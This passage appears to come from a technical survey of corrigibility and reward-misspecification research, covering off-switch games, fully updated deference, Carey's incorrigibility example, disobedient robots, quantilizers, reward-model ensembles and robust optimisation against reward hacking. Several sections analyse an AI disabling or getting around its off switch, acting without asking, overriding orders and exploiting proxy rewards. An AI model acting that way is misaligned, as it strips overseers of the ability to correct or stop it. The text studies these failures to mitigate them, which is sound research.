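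Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the action might be either good or bad. The advantage can be tiny, however. Suppose the assistant's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with a mean of 1. Asking the person then adds 0.40 to the expected value if the standard deviation is 2, but only 0.004 if it is 0.5. The game assumes that asking has no downside, but in practice even a slight delay could outweigh a gain as small as 0.004.

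For a person who makes mistakes, they derive

advantage of asking = σ² × s − |μ| × P(overruled)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the system's belief. The sensitivity s is how much more likely the person is to allow an action when its value rises by one unit, and P(overruled) is the chance that she rejects the system's best guess. Their example of low sensitivity is a toddler alone in a self-driving car, who should not have an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model to a system that has to estimate a person's utilities from what she communicates. If she is not fully rational, the system leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

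Designers cannot simply make a system as uncertain as possible, because it would do little of use. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' calculations, the system produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to ask but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

The theorem for rational people also assumes that the person knows enough to judge the plan. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an assistant has file-deletion code that works on only one of two versions of an operating system. The assistant knows which version the code works on, and the user knows which version she has. The payoffs in this table are made up for illustration, and all four cases are equally likely.

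| | Code for old version | Code for new version |
|---|---|---|
| User has old version | 2 | −6 |
| User has new version | −1 | 4 |

If the assistant always asks, the user cannot tell which code it has. She refuses on the old version, where the average is −2, and agrees on the new one, where it is 1.5, so the overall average is 0.75. If the assistant instead runs the code for the old version without asking, and asks only about the code for the new one, she can tell from a request which code it has. She then decides correctly every time she gets a request, and the average rises to 1.25. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and wants the same thing as the assistant. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a system of this kind shuts down when it should under four conditions, including that the system knows everything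 the person has observed and that she never requests an unnecessary shutdown.

### Assistance games at a larger scale

The off-switch game is a small *assistance game*, in which a person and a system share a reward function that only the person knows. The system gets no reward for a good rating itself, so in theory it has no reason to deceive the person. But it needs a model of how people act on their goals, and it has to plan while still uncertain about the goal, so earlier experiments allowed only a few possible goals.

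In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game in the style of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person sees the plan of a house and starts building it. The assistant sees her actions but not the plan. Both gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each incorrect one.

A standard reinforcement-learning method did badly. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the person's next actions and the rewards, and uses the predictions to search through possible plans. With a simulated person and houses that had not appeared in training, the results were:

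| | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70.8% | 200 | |
| Best version of the standard method | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

With the assistant, the simulated person completed more of the house with 21 percent fewer actions. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than alone, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the rest of the extra layer.

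This is the best evidence so far that a system can be uncertain about a complicated goal and still be useful. But the researchers gave each player a plan to follow, so each player's goal was exactly defined. The training and test houses also came from the same collection. The experiment could not show what happens when the true goal is unlike any goal the assistant considers possible.

### Fully updated deference

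Alice's assistant asks her about the holiday because she knows something it does not. Yudkowsky objects that a capable system could do better by learning what she knows and then acting without her, which is known as the problem of *fully updated deference*.

Suppose the assistant in the off-switch example can disable the switch, study Alice for longer and then decide, with an error rate of d. This is worth 0.6 − d, while asking her is worth 0.6 − e, so the assistant disables the switch whenever it expects d to be smaller than e. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that other sources of information could have this effect. Alice gets better decisions if the assistant is right about d, but if its model of her is wrong, d may be much higher than it calculates, and she can no longer stop it.

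Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange on this between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*. Russell replied that the system in Yudkowsky's example has ruled out the truth from the start, which would never happen with a sensible prior. He also pointed out that continuing to observe is itself an action, so the system has a reason to ask permission for that too, unless observing is certain to be harmless. He added that people would probably do far better than on their own even if the system ended up with a function slightly different from U, as long as pursuing it still gave them 99.9 percent of the utility they could have had.

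Yudkowsky answered that a system stops deferring when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can foresee that moment and protect itself beforehand. He expects any learning rule that people can currently state to end up far from human values. A perfect rule would produce a system that nobody needed to switch off, but not one that let people correct a flawed rule.

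Astral Codex Ten argues that the main question is whether the system could end up with a wrong model that no evidence would correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's results suggest that it could, because they show that no amount of observed behaviour can separate a person's goals from her biases without further assumptions. Russell's 99.9 percent figure also describes the result of optimising the function, which is the hard part to guarantee. But his reply is persuasive for systems that still have much to learn, because a well-calibrated Û gives them an incentive to ask, even if that incentive eventually disappears.

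### When the true function is not in the prior

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, calculates the effect of a programming error in an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A system chooses between a safe action worth 1 to a person and a risky one worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on what she wants. In one system in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the system calculate 54 instead of −50, so it takes the risky action whatever she tells it. She therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, the average is negative.

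An off switch that the system can choose to obey does not help, because a system that expects a reward of 54 has no reason to stop. A hard-wired switch does help, because the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A correct system takes the safe action and gets 1, while a faulty one heads for the risky action but is shut down before taking it, so the average is 0.9. But if the faulty system can get around the switch, the loss returns. Offering a large reward for shutting down does not work either, because then even correct systems shut down and achieve nothing.

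A missing feature can have the same effect as a wrong sign. Suppose Alice's assistant models her preferences using only taste and price. Three dishes score −1, 0 and 1 on both, and she orders the middle one because the others contain nuts. No weights on taste and price make the middle dish the best, so the assistant treats her order as a mistake and serves something else.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, simulated a robot that receives orders, infers what the person wants and may disobey. They proved that when the robot's model is correct and the person sometimes gives mistaken orders, acting on the inferred preferences does better than always obeying. When the model lacked some of the features the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the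 robot obeyed more than it should have but still did better than one that always obeyed. Designers who are unsure which features matter should therefore include extra ones rather than risk leaving some out.

Milli and colleagues also found a way to detect missing features. If the robot uses the preferences that make the orders most probable, it should agree with nearly every person's first order. Their robot obeyed its first ten orders while checking whether its model would have agreed with them. If the model often disagreed, the robot remained obedient. This improved results when features were missing and did little harm otherwise. The check would not detect a bias that the model can explain as a preference. For example, an assistant that knows about nutrition can fit Alice's mistaken belief about vegetables as a preference, so the check would miss it.

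### Limits on optimisation

A system can also limit how far it optimizes the approximation without representing its uncertainty. RLHF usually does this with a penalty on KL divergence, but designers must still choose how large a divergence to allow. One candidate is the limit from Aouad and colleagues' theorem, log(1 + 2pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a prompt.

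If p is 1 percent, the budget for 600 comparisons is 2.6, which is about equivalent to choosing the best of 34 answers. For 300,000 comparisons it is 8.7, or the best of about 16,000. If p were 0.1 percent, the larger data set would justify only the best of about 1,600. Since p is unknown, the rule is more useful for judging how the budget should grow with more comparisons than for setting its size. Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law does not give a figure for the budget either.

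Early stopping has the same problem, and as the example of tennis and piano showed, it also cannot repair the direction of the proxy.

A KL penalty limits the average change in a policy, so when errors have heavy tails, a policy can exploit a few extremely overrated answers at almost no cost. A *quantilizer*, which the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits the change for every answer separately. It takes the options that a trusted reference policy would produce, ranks them by Û and picks at random from the top share q. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. For any harm, measured as a cost that is never negative,

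expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the reference policy

If the reference policy suggests a poisonous recipe once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 1 percent suggests one at most once in 10,000 times, even if Û ranks every poisonous recipe at the top.

The table applies quantilizers to the earlier recipe example.

| Share q | Largest possible increase in cost | True utility, normal errors | True utility, heavy-tailed errors |
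|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 100 times | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times | 2.4 | 0.3 |

A designer who chooses 10 percent gives up half of what the 0.1 percent quantilizer would gain with normal errors, but gets three times as much if the errors have heavy tails. The guarantee depends on the quality of the reference policy, and it weakens over successive decisions. If a system quantilizes at 10 percent in each of six decisions, a harmful sequence can become a million times as likely as under the reference policy. Quantilizing also does not improve Û, so a recipe that the reference policy often suggests, and that people wrongly believe to be healthy, may well be in the top tenth.

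### Ensembles and pessimism

Reward models trained from different random starting points make somewhat different errors. An *ensemble* combines several of them, and the system optimises their average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. An answer that exploits an error in only one model then scores lower than it would under that model alone.

The earlier bound on regret shows why pessimism helps. If Û never overrates anything, only its underestimate of the best option can cause regret. The system may then miss a good option, but it cannot choose a terrible one when a much better one has a roughly accurate score. Aouad and colleagues cite a related result from 2023: a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, if the data cover the relevant answers. Like the robot that avoids gold, however,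 a pessimistic system ignores good options about which it has little evidence.

In experiments with a gold model, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found that using an ensemble cautiously nearly eliminated the fall in gold score under best-of-n selection and improved performance by up to 70 percent. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because all the models in an ensemble can make the same error.

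To see how much a shared error matters, suppose an assistant picks from 1,000 recipes using the average score of several reward models. Each model's error has the same variance as true utility. In the last column, half of each model's error variance comes from an error that all the models share.

| Number of models | True utility, independent errors | True utility, half the error shared |
|---|---|---|
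| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

An ensemble of 100 models comes close to choosing the best recipe if the models' errors are independent, but if they share an error, going from five models to 100 barely improves the choice. Penalizing disagreement does not correct a shared error either, because the models agree about it. Reward models fitted to the same comparisons share the annotators' mistakes. If people approve of convincing false answers, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, every model learns to score those answers highly, and their agreement makes the ensemble appear confident.

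### Optimising against the worst plausible reward

An ensemble covers only the reward functions that training produced. A more demanding approach is to consider every function that correlates with the proxy to a given degree on the reference policy's behaviour. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, who define reward hacking using this correlation, proposed penalising a policy during training for visiting different situations from the reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the policy to do as well as possible under whichever function in the set gives it the lowest reward.

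A small example shows why this can change the choice. Suppose a reference policy serves four dishes equally often. Scores are in standard deviations from the average, and the correlation r between the proxy and the true utility is 0.8.

| | Dish 1 | Dish 2 | Dish 3 | Dish 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| One possible true utility | −0.05 | 1.65 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

By the proxy, serving only dish 1 is as good as alternating between dishes 1 and 2. But if the second row is true, serving only dish 1 is slightly worse than the reference policy, which averages 0. Alternating earns 0.8 under every function with this correlation. Liu and colleagues' general guarantee is

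gain in true utility ≥ r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

where P is the policy's average proxy score. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², is another measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It is 3 for serving only dish 1 and 1 for alternating, which gives guarantees of −0.05 and 0.8. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's penalty depends on χ² alone. Subtracting P² removes the part of the movement that the proxy itself justifies, so the new method charges nothing for alternating.

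Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, tomato watering and RLHF. In the RLHF test, a reward model with 70 million parameters was the proxy and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. Their policies had better worst-case scores than those trained with Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's method and, despite the extra caution, remained competitive on the true reward. In the RLHF test, an ensemble improved the true reward only slightly and had a lower worst-case score than Liu and colleagues' method.

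The worst-case score favours the new method, because the method optimises it. Liu and colleagues also excluded from the score any runs in which the policy reached situations that the reference policy never visits, and reported separately how often these runs occurred. The omission is important because the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward could be in those situations. More thorough training of the part of the system that detects such situations made them rarer.

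The guarantee also requires a value for r, which nobody can calculate without knowing U. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one that gave the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. A developer might estimate r by comparing the proxy with people's ratings, but if the ratings share the proxy's bias, the estimate will be too high.

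Another version tested assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This makes the worst case less extreme and easier to interpret, since the weights show which features a policy neglects. This version lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features that the proxy lacked. In the traffic test, for instance, the proxy measured vehicle speed, but people cared about the length of their commute.

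### Learning during deployment

All these safeguards restrict what a system does with a fixed body of evidence. *Online preference learning* instead adds evidence while the system operates, by asking people to compare options that the current policy produces and then updating Û.

This works well against errors caused by a lack of data. In the exercise example, the assistant had no data on weeks with more than three hours of exercise. If it asks Alice to compare 10 hours with 20 before recommending 20, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.993 that she prefers 10. One answer about an amount the assistant is considering is more useful than thousands about amounts already covered by its data.

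In 2017, Christiano and other researchers trained agents on comparisons of short video clips. When they collected all the comparisons at the start instead of during training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score. Asking questions can also keep a robot from being needlessly cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential for inverse reward design, because a robot could use them to find out whether unfamiliar ground is lava or gold.

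Designs that treat the approximation as uncertain take up people's time and allow some harm while people are still teaching the system. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot eventually gained more by correcting the orders of a very irrational person than those of a nearly rational one, but it took longer to learn what the irrational person wanted because her orders were noisier. Some questions also come too late. Alice can stop exercising after one exhausting week, but she cannot undo some other decisions, and she may be unable to judge a plan she has never experienced.

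Collecting more feedback doesn't correct errors in the feedback itself. For example, the thumbs-up ratings behind the sycophantic GPT-4o update came from people using the deployed product. Deliberate interventions can expose some biases, but they can also leave the user worse off, for instance by ruining a dinner.

The content and timing of the questions Alice is asked therefore matter more than their number. If she rates a plan immediately and again a month later, after seeing the results, her second rating can contradict the first, which gives the assistant evidence that her first ratings were mistaken. But the assistant has to wait a month for each second rating, and it still learns nothing about consequences she has not noticed.
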